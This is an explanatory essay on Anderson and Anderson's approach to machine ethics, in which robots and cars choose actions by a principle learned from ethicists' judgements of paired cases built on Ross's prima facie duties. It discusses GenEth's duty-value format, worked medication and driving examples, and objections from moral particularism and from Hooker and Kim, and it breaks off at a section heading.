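# Choosing actions by an ethical preference learned from cases

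## What it means to choose by a learned ethical preference

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with how machines ought to treat people. In one method, a machine compares the actions open to it two at a time and takes the ethically preferable one. People first judge which of two actions is better in a number of cases, and a learning program generalises from their judgements. The machine then applies the result to situations that nobody judged. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have worked out the fullest version of this method.

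Anderson and Anderson's usual example is a robot that helps the staff of an assisted living facility. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes a day of its work. The robot tells a resident that it is time for a medication meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and wants to take it later, so the robot accepts the delay and fetches a book for someone who can't reach it. By the time it reminds him again, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medication. He ignores the robot. It could remind him a third time, warn him that it can't accept another delay, notify a nurse, see to somebody else, or recharge its batteries, which are running low. In the story it explains the problem to him, gets no response, finds a nurse, and then goes to recharge.

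A programmer who wanted this behaviour might begin with rules that each require or forbid one act, such as "report every refusal", "never interrupt a conversation twice" and "always recharge below a certain level". These rules give no way to choose among several acts that break none of them, and a robot that stands in its corner all day may well break none. When every act breaks some rule, the robot has no permitted act. A rule like "report every refusal" also applies equally to a skipped vitamin and a skipped heart drug, unless the programmer thought of the exception.

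A preference relation lets the robot compare any two actions, such as recharging and notifying a nurse, to determine whether one is ethically preferable to the other. Standing in the corner is now the wrong choice whenever fetching a book would be better. Anderson and Anderson regard this as the method's main attraction, since ethical considerations can lead a robot to help someone as well as keep it from doing harm. They consider even a robot's staying awake when it could sleep to be a choice with an ethical side, because it uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

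Anderson and Anderson give two reasons against writing the rules by hand. First, designers could hardly anticipate every decision a robot might face and program the right response to each (*Robot Be Good*, Scientific American, October 2010). Second, designers who know this tend to be overcautious. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the Andersons complain that developers have mostly dealt with ethical worries by blocking unacceptable behaviour ad hoc, which often restricts what a system may do, and where, more than necessary. For example, a robot that may never disturb a resident can't remind him to take his pills.

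Ranking the rules by importance helps less than one might expect. In Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. The *Scientific American* article recalls an Asimov story in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The robot must obey, because obedience ranks above self-preservation however silly the order or great the loss, and it can't defend itself without hurting them. The ranking seems to lack a way for the weight of a consideration to depend on the situation. Moral philosophers had developed a theory of that kind long before anyone tried to apply it to robots.

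### Ross's duties and the rule he did not give

The theory comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but finds that he could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Most people would think him justified in breaking the promise. Kant's view can't explain why, since Kant allowed no exception to promise-keeping for the sake of relieving distress. G. E. Moore's view explains it easily, because it holds that the only duty is to produce the most good, and preventing the accident produces more good than keeping the promise.

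Ross thought Moore's explanation too simple. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for someone who was promised nothing. On Moore's view, the second act is the duty. Ross doubted that anyone really thinks so, though a much larger difference might justify breaking the promise. A promise therefore has its own, limited weight.

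Ross called a consideration of this sort a prima facie duty, meaning a duty that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this as the most innovative element of his theory. Ross apologised for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests something that may vanish on a closer look, and he meant a real feature of the act. A duty still matters after it is overridden, so the man who misses his appointment rightly feels some compunction and owes his friend some kind of amends.

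Ross's provisional list has seven entries:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and not lying;
- reparation for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude for services received;
- justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit;
- beneficence, or making others better off;
- self-improvement;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete, and a few pages later he grouped justice, self-improvement and beneficence under a general duty to produce good. In *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, Skelton (2024) therefore counts five basic duties. The exact number matters little for what follows, since the Andersons use different duties in different domains.

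How the duties combine does matter. Ross already identifies the right act by comparison, as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness among all the acts open to a person. He never explains how to strike this balance, though he does say that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a great deal of weight, and that the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to help them. These are tendencies, and as Skelton reads him, some duties normally come first but any of them can be outweighed. Beyond that, Ross sees no general rules for comparing the duties, and he relies on a line from Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." He compares the verdict to judging a poem's overall beauty, which nobody does by reasoning from its particular merits and defects. He also points out that Moore is no better off, because Moore has to weigh knowledge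 against pleasure with only opinion to go on.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that a person who may settle conflicts between duties by intuition can rationalise doing whatever he likes, by declaring that the duty on his side is the important one. They add that without a decision procedure the theory can be inconsistent, because one duty makes an act right and another makes the same act wrong. The charge of inconsistency seems unfair, because for Ross a prima facie duty only counts for or against an act, and two considerations that pull in opposite directions don't contradict each other. The charge that the theory is incomplete without a decision procedure is much stronger, particularly for machines, because Ross could tell his readers to reflect and then judge, but a programmer in 2006 had no way to give a machine that judgement.

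The Andersons propose to recover the missing rule from ethicists' judgements. If ethicists agree on which duty should take priority in many particular conflicts, their verdicts may follow a pattern that none of them has put into words. So the Andersons collect conflicts on which ethicists agree, have a learning program extract a general principle, test the principle on further cases, and refine it where it goes wrong. They take this back-and-forth between cases and principles from John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium.

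Ross would probably have been doubtful, because he denied that there are general rules for weighing duties across the whole of life. But the Andersons want a rule for only one type of dilemma in one domain, with a handful of duties and a few coarse degrees of each, and such a rule could exist even if Ross was right. They differ from him more seriously over how far to trust judgements about particular cases. Anderson and Anderson report that defenders of prima facie duties find it intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in such cases, but Ross called the verdict on a particular act a considered opinion and never more than that, and thought that anyone who acts on it takes a moral risk. The program learns from these verdicts, so a mistake in them becomes a mistake in the principle. To guard against this, the Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree, and they would keep machines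 from deciding where ethicists disagree.

### From JEREMY to the value driven agent

Before turning to Ross, the Andersons wrote JEREMY, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each affected person would get, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the products. An act that is somewhat likely to please one person very much (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to displease another somewhat (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) scores 0.2, so it ranks above an act that affects nobody. The arithmetic worked, but Anderson and colleagues saw a problem with the theory, which would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

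MedEthEx, which the Andersons described in 2006, was the first system to learn. It advised healthcare workers on a single dilemma: when a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a patient with long-standing religious beliefs refuses, because of them, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The judged answer is to accept the refusal, since the decision is fully his own. From four training cases, the program learned a principle that covered the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. The Andersons started with an adviser for practical reasons. A human user can supply the facts of the case and still make the decisions that ethicists disagree about, and the Andersons expected the public to accept a machine more easily if it only gave advice.

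By 2007 they had carried the same principle over to EthEl, a medication reminder system that acted on its own conclusions. It worked out when to remind a patient and when a refusal had become serious enough to tell an overseer, most likely a doctor. The dilemma was close enough to the old one for "notify the overseer" to take the place of "try again". In 2010 they reported that they had put a learned principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, which could walk up to a patient, bring the medication, talk, and e-mail the overseer. To their knowledge it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions, though it had only a few to choose from. (They also use the name EthEl for the more capable robot whose imagined day opened this account.)

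The next system, GenEth, was a tool for making principles. Anderson and Anderson presented it in *GenEth* (2014) as a "general ethical dilemma analyzer". An ethicist chooses a domain and describes cases to the system, and their dialogue produces the relevant features, the duties and a principle. One of the domains was driving, where the question was when a car should take control from its driver. A journal version, *GenEth*, appeared in 2018.

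The Andersons then worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute to build a robot that uses such a principle all the time. They call it a value driven agent, which picks its next action by ranking its options with a principle learned from cases. *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) introduced it at a workshop in San Francisco. Slides from the same year, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), show the robot's perceptions feeding a table of possible actions, from which the robot uses the principle to select one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) gives the fullest description and covers both a simulated and a physical version. The paper appeared online in October 2018 and in print in 2019.

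### Whether a learned principle is still a rule

An obvious objection is that the program learned a rule that a doctor could have written. In slightly different words from those Scientific American printed, the principle learned for the 2010 robot was to challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm, or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The program learned this principle while the Andersons were designing the software, and they then coded it into the robot. The robot would have behaved in exactly the same way if a programmer had written the same principle from scratch.

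The reply is correct, but the Andersons' argument mixes two separate questions. One is whether a machine compares its options or checks them singly, and the other is whether its standard comes from a designer or from cases. JEREMY compared options by a formula that its designers wrote. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor suggested in 2006 that neural networks could learn from cases to recognise acceptable decisions, which would be learning without a ranking. So the complaint that ad hoc bans narrow what a robot may do is an argument for comparing options, and a hand-written formula would answer it as well as a learned preference. A rule and a preference also hardly differ when there are only two options, as in MedEthEx, because preferring one is then equivalent to having a rule for when to choose it. The difference begins to show when a robot must choose among recharging, reminding,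 warning and notifying.

The argument from foresight is stronger, but although designers no longer have to foresee every act, they still have to foresee what could make an act better or worse. A principle about harm, benefit and autonomy can apply to a situation that no designer listed. In the Andersons' example, a robot that has learned to settle who gets the television remote must now decide who gets to read a new book. But a person or a sensor still has to supply the amount of harm, benefit and autonomy each option involves. If privacy matters in the new situation and nobody thought to include it, it will not affect the robot's decision.

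The remaining argument for learning is that people often find it easier to judge a conflict than to state the rule behind their judgement. Ross held this view, and the Andersons say that, as far as they know, nobody had stated MedEthEx's principle before the program found it. A learned principle also has a use that a doctor's card lacks. When somebody asks why the robot went to the nurse, its keepers can point to the part of the principle that determined its choice, and then to the judged cases behind that part. Some writers would keep the cases and drop the general principle, treating each earlier decision as a precedent that constrains later ones.

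In the Andersons' version, an action is described by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, each recorded as a degree of presence or absence. Each feature brings a duty to minimise or maximise it. A list of whole numbers, called duty values, represents the action, with positive values for duties it satisfies and negative values for duties it violates. A case consists of two such lists and a judgement of which action is preferable. From a set of cases, inductive logic programming finds a principle that returns true for each judged pair and false for the same pair in reverse. The robot calculates the current duty values of every action available to it, sorts the actions by the principle, and performs the highest-ranked one until the situation changes, then sorts again.

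## Ethically relevant features and the duties attached to them

GenEth, Anderson and Anderson's tool for making principles, starts with no built-in information about harm, autonomy or any other moral consideration, only a format for recording them. An ethically relevant feature is an aspect of an action that bears on whether the action is right. GenEth stores each feature as a whole number that gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).

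The value of a duty to maximise a feature is the feature's number, and the value of a duty to minimise it is that number with its sign reversed. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) explain in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that a value of zero means the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug and will be harmed without it. A robot can accept the refusal, or it can notify a doctor, which prevents the harm but goes against the patient's wishes.

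| | Harm | Duty to minimise harm | Respect for autonomy | Duty to maximise respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the doctor | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The list of duty values is therefore (1, −1) for notifying and (−1, 1) for accepting. The learning program uses only these lists, so it makes no difference whether a designer words a feature positively or negatively. All five duties in GenEth's driving example are duties to maximise, because the Andersons chose positively worded features such as "prevention of collision". Liao and the Andersons give their eldercare robot a duty to minimise "non-interaction", which is equivalent to a duty to maximise interaction.

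The method therefore also treats two actions with the same list as ethically the same. A robot's bringing the medication politely and its bringing it rudely have the same list until somebody adds a feature for courtesy.

### Where the duties come from

An ethicist who enters a case tells GenEth which of two actions is preferable and how far a feature is present in or absent from one of them. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise the feature if it is present in the preferable action or absent from the other, and a duty to minimise it if it is absent from the preferable action or present in the other. In the example above, the ethicist prefers notifying, and harm is present in accepting the refusal, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm.

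This inference assumes that the feature is what made the preferable action preferable, which is often false. If a drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, the ethicist prefers to accept the refusal. Benefit is absent from that action, so the inferred duty is to *minimise* benefit. The Andersons met this case in their work on medication reminders. GenEth prompts the user to confirm each duty, and when the user rejected this one, it switched to a duty to maximise benefit. Notifying then did better on the only duty involved, although the user had judged it the worse action. GenEth requires the preferable action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompted the user for another feature, and the user supplied respect for autonomy. The user then added values for autonomy to the earlier case about harm.

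New features and wider ranges are also added when two cases have identical duty values but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the values don't yet reflect. In the Andersons' next case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and notifying was preferable. With only −1 and 1 available for benefit, this case had the same duty values as the one about slight comfort. The user widened the range to −2 through 2 and gave the outer values to the considerable benefit.

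In 1986, the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan criticized similar formats for describing everything by a fixed set of attributes. Anderson and Anderson answer that GenEth's set isn't fixed, because GenEth adds or removes features and ranges as the cases require. The set can still only be as good as the cases used to build it.

### What the numbers measure

The definitions don't specify whether the numbers are ranks or amounts. If they are ranks, a benefit of 2 is greater than a benefit of 1, but we can't tell by how much. If they are amounts, the difference between 1 and 2 is the same as the difference between −1 and 0. An ethicist who calls one benefit small and another considerable seems only to have ranked them.

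GenEth, however, compares actions by their duty differentials, and subtracting values is meaningful only if they are amounts. Suppose one action has a benefit value of 2 and its alternative has 0, while in another case the values are 1 and −1. The differential is 2 in both cases, so a principle has to treat them alike as far as benefit goes. If the values were only ranks, one could change the highest level from 2 to 5 without changing the order. The first differential would then be 5 and the second would still be 2, so a principle that required at least 3 would distinguish the cases.

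Only some requirements depend on the steps of a duty's scale being comparable. A requirement that the differential be at least 1 is met whenever the first action does better on that duty, so ranks are enough to check it. A requirement of at least −1 does need comparable steps, because it allows the first action to do worse by one step. The principle that GenEth learned for driving has requirements of both kinds. One of its clauses lets the car take over if doing so is better for keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse for preventing harm to persons. Each minimum applies to a single duty, so nobody has to compare a step of harm with a step of autonomy.

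Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability off the list of features and call them "meta-features", which affect the values of features. The principle takes the amount of harm an action involves as an input, and another part of the machine works out how much harm there is at this moment and how likely that figure is to be correct. This seems right for time. Skipping a painkiller matters little while the patient is comfortable and a great deal once the pain is close, but the duty to minimise harm is the same throughout.

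Probability is harder to represent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death and a certain headache might both get a value of −1 on the duty to minimise harm, and the principle would then treat them as equal in every comparison. JEREMY, the Andersons' early utilitarian program, multiplied pleasure by likelihood. GenEth has no such formula, so whoever assigns the values also decides how much a risk counts. The Andersons consider adding probability to the principle itself, by attaching to each clause a degree of certainty that depends on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on its cases. But that would measure confidence in a verdict rather than a patient's risk of dying.

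### Features that change sides

If each feature has one duty with one direction, the feature always counts on the same side. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that features are this consistent. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which in its more cautious form holds that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. His main argument for particularism is holism about reasons. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) defines holism as the view that every non-moral feature that counts for or against an action in one possible situation counts the other way, or doesn't count at all, in some other possible situation.

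The fact that someone would enjoy doing something is normally a reason for them to do it, but when someone tortures a cat for fun, their enjoyment seems to make the act worse. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps no reason at all if the lender stole it.

Dancy holds that Tyler's pleasure does not count in favour at all, whereas a defender of fixed directions might say that it does but that the cat's suffering outweighs it. Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, illustrates his claim with an example about belief. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But for someone who believes they are under the influence of a drug that swaps red and blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. It would be odd to insist that it is still a weak reason to think it is red.

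The Andersons' format can't express such a reversal. A clause is a list of minimum differentials, so once an action passes, raising any of its duty values can't make it fail. Suppose two people torture cats, the cats suffer equally, and only one of the torturers enjoys it. An ethicist judges the joyless act less bad. If the duty to maximise pleasure has a value of 1 for the joyful act and −1 for the joyless one, the joyless act has a differential of −2 on pleasure and 0 on every other duty. Any clause that accepts −2 also accepts 2, so a principle that prefers the joyless act to the joyful one must also prefer the joyful act to the joyless one, and no choice of minimums fits the ethicist's verdict.

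GenEth would respond by prompting for another feature, and many philosophers would do the same. They would say that "pleasure" was too coarse and should be split into innocent pleasure, which one ought to maximise, and pleasure in another's suffering, which one ought to minimise. Each new feature always counts in the same direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a similar example with killing, which can count against an act in most settings and in favour of it in self-defence. It is much harder to think of a setting where killing a little girl merely for one's own pleasure would count in an act's favour.

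In one sense, a feature can always be split. Particularists and their opponents mostly agree that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so there is always some difference to turn into a feature. If all else fails, the feature can be a complete description of the situation. Berker calls counterexamples to holism that rest on this trick "cheap". The trick is also useless for a learning program, because a feature that describes one situation completely will never occur again, and a principle made of such features can only repeat the verdicts it was learned from.

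The splitting must stop early enough for the features to recur, but Dancy thinks there is no obvious stopping point. Having promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless the thing is immoral, or unless somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. He adds that the absence of force isn't itself a reason to keep a promise, but only allows the promise to be one. The distinction matters little for choosing an action, but a machine that explained its choice by citing the absence of force would be giving the wrong reason.

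Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must have something in common, because otherwise nobody could learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples. Dancy replies that people learn the word "bird" from typical birds and still recognise a penguin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McKeever and Ridge argue that people could not judge new situations as reliably as they do unless a finite number of considerations mattered, and a finite number of conditions switched them on and off in regular ways. If so, a finite list of well-chosen features could exist even if holism is true. The dispute is unresolved and seems unlikely to be settled for the whole of morality.

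The Andersons don't need to settle whether holism is true for all of morality. Holism is a claim about *possible* situations, and a robot in a care home will meet only some of them. The robot that Liao and colleagues describe has seven duties and ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 situations, none of which involves a torturer. A decision tree computes its duty values from these perceptions. If an act that is normally good for a patient is bad for him in one of these situations, the tree can give it a negative value there, so the feature never has to be split.

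The drawback is that the principle explains less as the decision tree handles more. The project ethicist supplies the examples used to build the tree, and these record an act's duty values in a situation without giving any reason for them. Also, neither the tree nor the principle can account for a reversal that depends on something the robot doesn't perceive. For example, one patient refuses a drug after thinking it over, and another refuses because he is confused and believes it is poison. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to accept the first refusal and arguably no reason to accept the second, but the robot perceives "refused medication" in both cases.

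Designers can reduce the danger by choosing features that are unlikely to count for an act in one case and against it in another. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) discusses a weak particularism on which some considerations always count the same way and others do not. Berker notes that even Dancy has allowed that intentionally inflicting undeserved pain may always count against an act. Harm and respect for autonomy are better candidates than pleasure because they are already partly moral notions, but they may still not count the same way in every case. Dancy says that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without that giving anyone a reason to do it.

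### One manager and ten thousand shareholders

Dancy also denies that reasons always combine by simple addition, and the Andersons agree. They chose to learn clauses partly because they had proved that fixed weights, one for each duty, couldn't reproduce the judgements they were trying to capture. They disagree with particularists who think that no finite formula could do so, since a principle is a finite formula. Their rejection of simple addition matters for an objection by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which works only if duty values are added together.

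Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a manager unjustly accused of fraud. Her company testifies falsely against her and gets her sent to prison, to satisfy the media and raise the share price. Ten thousand people each gain a little, for a total benefit of 10,000. Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons' system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to condemn the company. If there were only one shareholder, the benefit would be 1 and a score of −2 would presumably be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

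The system does not add the benefit to the autonomy score. Suppose false testimony scores 10,000 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, while refusing to testify scores 0 and 2. The differentials for refusing over testifying are then −10,000 on benefit and 4 on autonomy. A clause that requires at least 3 on autonomy and sets no minimum for benefit returns true. It would still return true with a million shareholders, because the autonomy differential would not change.

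That only shows that a suitable principle exists. The principle must also return false for testifying over refusing, where the differentials are 10,000 and −4, so it can't have a clause that a large benefit satisfies on its own. The principle that the Andersons obtained for medication reminders has such a clause, which makes notifying preferable whenever its differential on benefit is at least 3, whatever happens to autonomy. This is reasonable for one patient and his own health. But if benefits add up over people, and each shareholder has 1 with the extra money and −1 without it, two shareholders are enough to make a differential of 4, and the clause would favor testifying, which sends the manager to prison.

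Entering her case would expose the mistake, but moving the minimums might not correct it. If framing her and notifying a doctor both scored −1 on autonomy, and the alternative to each scored 1, the program would have to accept a loss of 2 on autonomy for a benefit of 4 but reject the same loss for a benefit of 10,000. No list of minimums can do this, for the same reason that none could handle the joyless torturer. Somebody would have to widen the range for autonomy, because prison is a more serious violation than a message to a doctor, or separate benefits to the person whose wishes the machine overrides from benefits to other people. Thresholds therefore avoid the arithmetic problem as long as the features draw the right distinctions.

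One could also decline to add benefits across people, since GenEth's definitions don't require it. The benefit value could instead be the largest gain that any one person receives, so that 10,000 small gains would still count as 1. But the Andersons have also used GenEth for search and rescue, where a robot with such values would have no reason to save ten people before one unless the number of people were added as a further feature.

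Hooker and Kim also object that the Andersons have no adequate account of autonomy, a problem that thresholds don't solve. They propose that an agent violates someone's autonomy by interfering with that person's plan of action, which includes the conditions under which the person means to act. If somebody pulls you back as you are about to cross an empty street, this violates your autonomy, but if a car is coming that you haven't noticed, the same pull doesn't, because you planned to cross only when the road was clear. This is a principled way to divide a feature that seems to count for an action in some cases and against it in others, and it is much better than adding exceptions one at a time.

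Under Hooker and Kim's definition, a medication-reminder robot doesn't violate a patient's autonomy by telling a supervisor that he has refused a drug, because this doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do. It could violate his autonomy if he lost privileges as a result, unless he had given informed consent to the arrangement. Their definition is probably too narrow, since a patient can reasonably resent being reported on even when it interferes with none of his plans. But if they are right, notifying scores 0 on autonomy, not the negative value the Andersons gave it. In the case of the drug that brings slight comfort, notifying would then do better on benefit and no worse on autonomy, so nothing would support the ethicist's verdict that the robot should leave the patient alone.

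## Cases as judged comparisons, and whose judgement they record

GenEth represents an ethicist's verdict as a short list of numbers, calculated by subtracting the duty values of the other action from those of the preferable action. Suppose a patient refuses a drug, and the ethicist prefers notifying the doctor, with values (1, −1) for harm and autonomy, to accepting the refusal, with values (−1, 1). GenEth stores this case as (2, −2).

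GenEth also subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses every sign and gives the negative case (−2, 2), for which a principle has to return false. The format can't record ties, since an ethicist who thinks two actions are equally good can't name a preferable one.

### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the format with a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The numbers in each list stand for five duties, in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people.

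| Case | Situation | Take control | Do not take control | Preferable | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
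| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a hay bale; a vehicle close behind would hit the car, and there is no way to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
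| 6 | The car is about to hit a person, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In every case, taking control scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone scores 1, so taking control is 2 points worse on autonomy. In case 1 nothing counts in favour of taking control, because the driver is already avoiding the object.

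Some of the numbers are hard to defend. Failing to save the pedestrian in case 6 scores −1 on preventing harm, while letting the driver brake for the hay bale in case 4 scores −2, though few people would think a rear-end collision worse than running somebody over. The Andersons widened the range for harm when they entered case 4, but apparently didn't use the wider range for the pedestrian. The learned principle gives the same verdict on case 6 with either number, but the numbers would be misleading in a case where the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and causing a rear-end collision. In case 3, letting the driver speed scores 1 on preventing harm because the passenger needs a hospital, with no deduction for the risk of hitting other people.

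### What the subtraction discards

A principle treats pairs of actions alike if they have the same differentials, so one verdict can settle many pairs. In the driving example, three duties have values from −2 to 2 and two have values from −1 to 1. This allows 1,265,625 ordered pairs of actions but only 18,225 different lists of differentials, so each verdict settles about 69 pairs on average. However, some pairs with the same differentials may deserve different verdicts.

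Suppose a care robot has a duty to maximise a resident's well-being and a duty to respect his autonomy. Well-being is 2 if he is delighted, 1 if he is content, −1 if he is in pain and −2 if he is in severe pain. One afternoon the robot offers to take him to a concert he would love, but he prefers to stay in his room, where he will be content. Leaving him there has the values (1, 1), with well-being first and autonomy second, and pressing him to go has (2, −1). Most people would leave him there, so the case is the first pair minus the second, (−1, 2). The −1 is the loss in going from delighted to content, and going from pain to severe pain would also be a loss of 1.

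That night he falls, hurts his wrist, and tells the robot not to fetch anyone. He will be in pain even with a nurse's help, and in severe pain by morning without it. Fetching the nurse has the values (−1, −1), obeying him has (−2, 1), and most people would fetch the nurse. Subtracting the values of obeying from those of fetching gives the case (1, −2), which is the negative of the concert case. Any principle that makes the robot fetch the nurse therefore also makes it press him to go to the concert.

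Separate duties for pleasure and pain would solve the problem, and the Andersons do separate benefit from harm in their medication cases. The concert would then affect only pleasure and autonomy, and the fall only pain and autonomy. Stretching the scale could also work, so that severe pain scores −4 and fetching the nurse scores 3 points better on well-being. The driving example does neither for collisions. In case 4, having a lesser crash instead of a worse one gives a differential of 1, and so would keeping a very safe distance instead of a safe one.

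### How GenEth detects a contradiction

GenEth can find cases with identical duty values and opposite verdicts by comparing numbers. A new case contradicts an old one when its differentials are the negatives of the old one's.

Cases 3 and 5 would contradict each other if GenEth had no feature for harm and recorded all speeding as a violation of 1. The hospital run would be (0, 0, 2, −2) and the unexplained speeding (0, 0, −2, 2). An ethicist could remove the contradiction by adding harm to persons as a feature, since it is at stake only on the hospital run. The ethicist could also use a finer scale, recording a violation of 2 for drivers far above the limit, or withdraw a verdict, perhaps after deciding that speeding to the hospital endangers too many other people.

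These repairs teach the program different things. With the feature for harm, it can learn that an emergency excuses speeding. With only the finer degree, it learns to tolerate slight speeding for any reason and cannot excuse a driver who is far above the limit because a passenger is dying. GenEth can show that some difference is missing, but the ethicist has to know which difference matters. The published cases use both the feature and the finer degree.

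Verdicts can also clash without being exact opposites, because a clause is a list of minimums. Adding two cases' differentials duty by duty tests for such a clash. If none of the sums is above zero, the negative of one case does at least as well as the other case on every duty. Any clause that accepts that other case then also accepts the negative, so no principle fits both verdicts. The concert and the fall fail this test, with sums of 0 and 0, while every pair of driving cases passes it.

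### The argument from ethicists' consensus

A set of verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong, so it matters who gives them. The Andersons want ethicists to give them. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) says that ethics looks easy because everybody makes ethical decisions daily, but that it takes much study and experience. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion, Susan Leigh Anderson adds that humans are prone to unethical behaviour, so she wouldn't build all human values into machines and would want them to do better than copy what people do.

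The Andersons argue that for many particular dilemmas there is agreement on both the relevant features and the right action, and that most ethicists accept this. This is their answer to the objection that ethical judgements are relative to a society or a person, so no expert can get them right. They admit that some domains lack such agreement, but they expect to find it in eldercare, assisted driving, and search and rescue, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

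In 2014, Anderson and Anderson held that machines should not decide questions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A year later, they extended this to any question on which there is "no consensus at present", which includes questions that ethicists have yet to work through. They still see a use for GenEth on such questions, because it can show whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, about their degrees, or about their relative weight.

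The Andersons say little about why agreement should be easier to reach about machines. Susan Leigh Anderson's remarks in the 2021 discussion suggest that one reason is that nobody yet needs to respect a machine's autonomy. A robot insulted by a patient has no claims of its own, as a nurse would, so there is less to disagree about. This helps when a machine deals with one person. But when two residents want the robot at once, or a car must endanger either its passenger or a pedestrian, the conflict is between people, and ethicists have no special reason to agree on it.

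Hooker and Kim object to relying on intuition at all. They say that an intuition isn't an argument and that irrelevant details of a situation can sway it. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's, and cite a 2016 review by Schwitzgebel and Rust. They admit in a footnote that the review is about whether ethicists *behave* in line with their beliefs, but argue that because people often act on intuition, the research on behaviour implies that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. This inference is weak, because an ethicist who thinks she should give more to charity and doesn't may have judged correctly and then failed to act.

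They also argue that because autonomous cars exist largely to avoid human error, machine ethics should avoid human intuition. But braking too late is a different kind of mistake from the one an ethicist makes when she misjudges a case at her desk.

Hooker and Kim would instead derive a machine's rules from consistency. The reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Stealing a watch because you want one and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same. This is a serious alternative, but their argument still relies on intuition. Their example of the manager whose company has her jailed to raise the share price counts against the Andersons only if the reader already judges that jailing her would be wrong.

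### Experiments on philosophers' judgements

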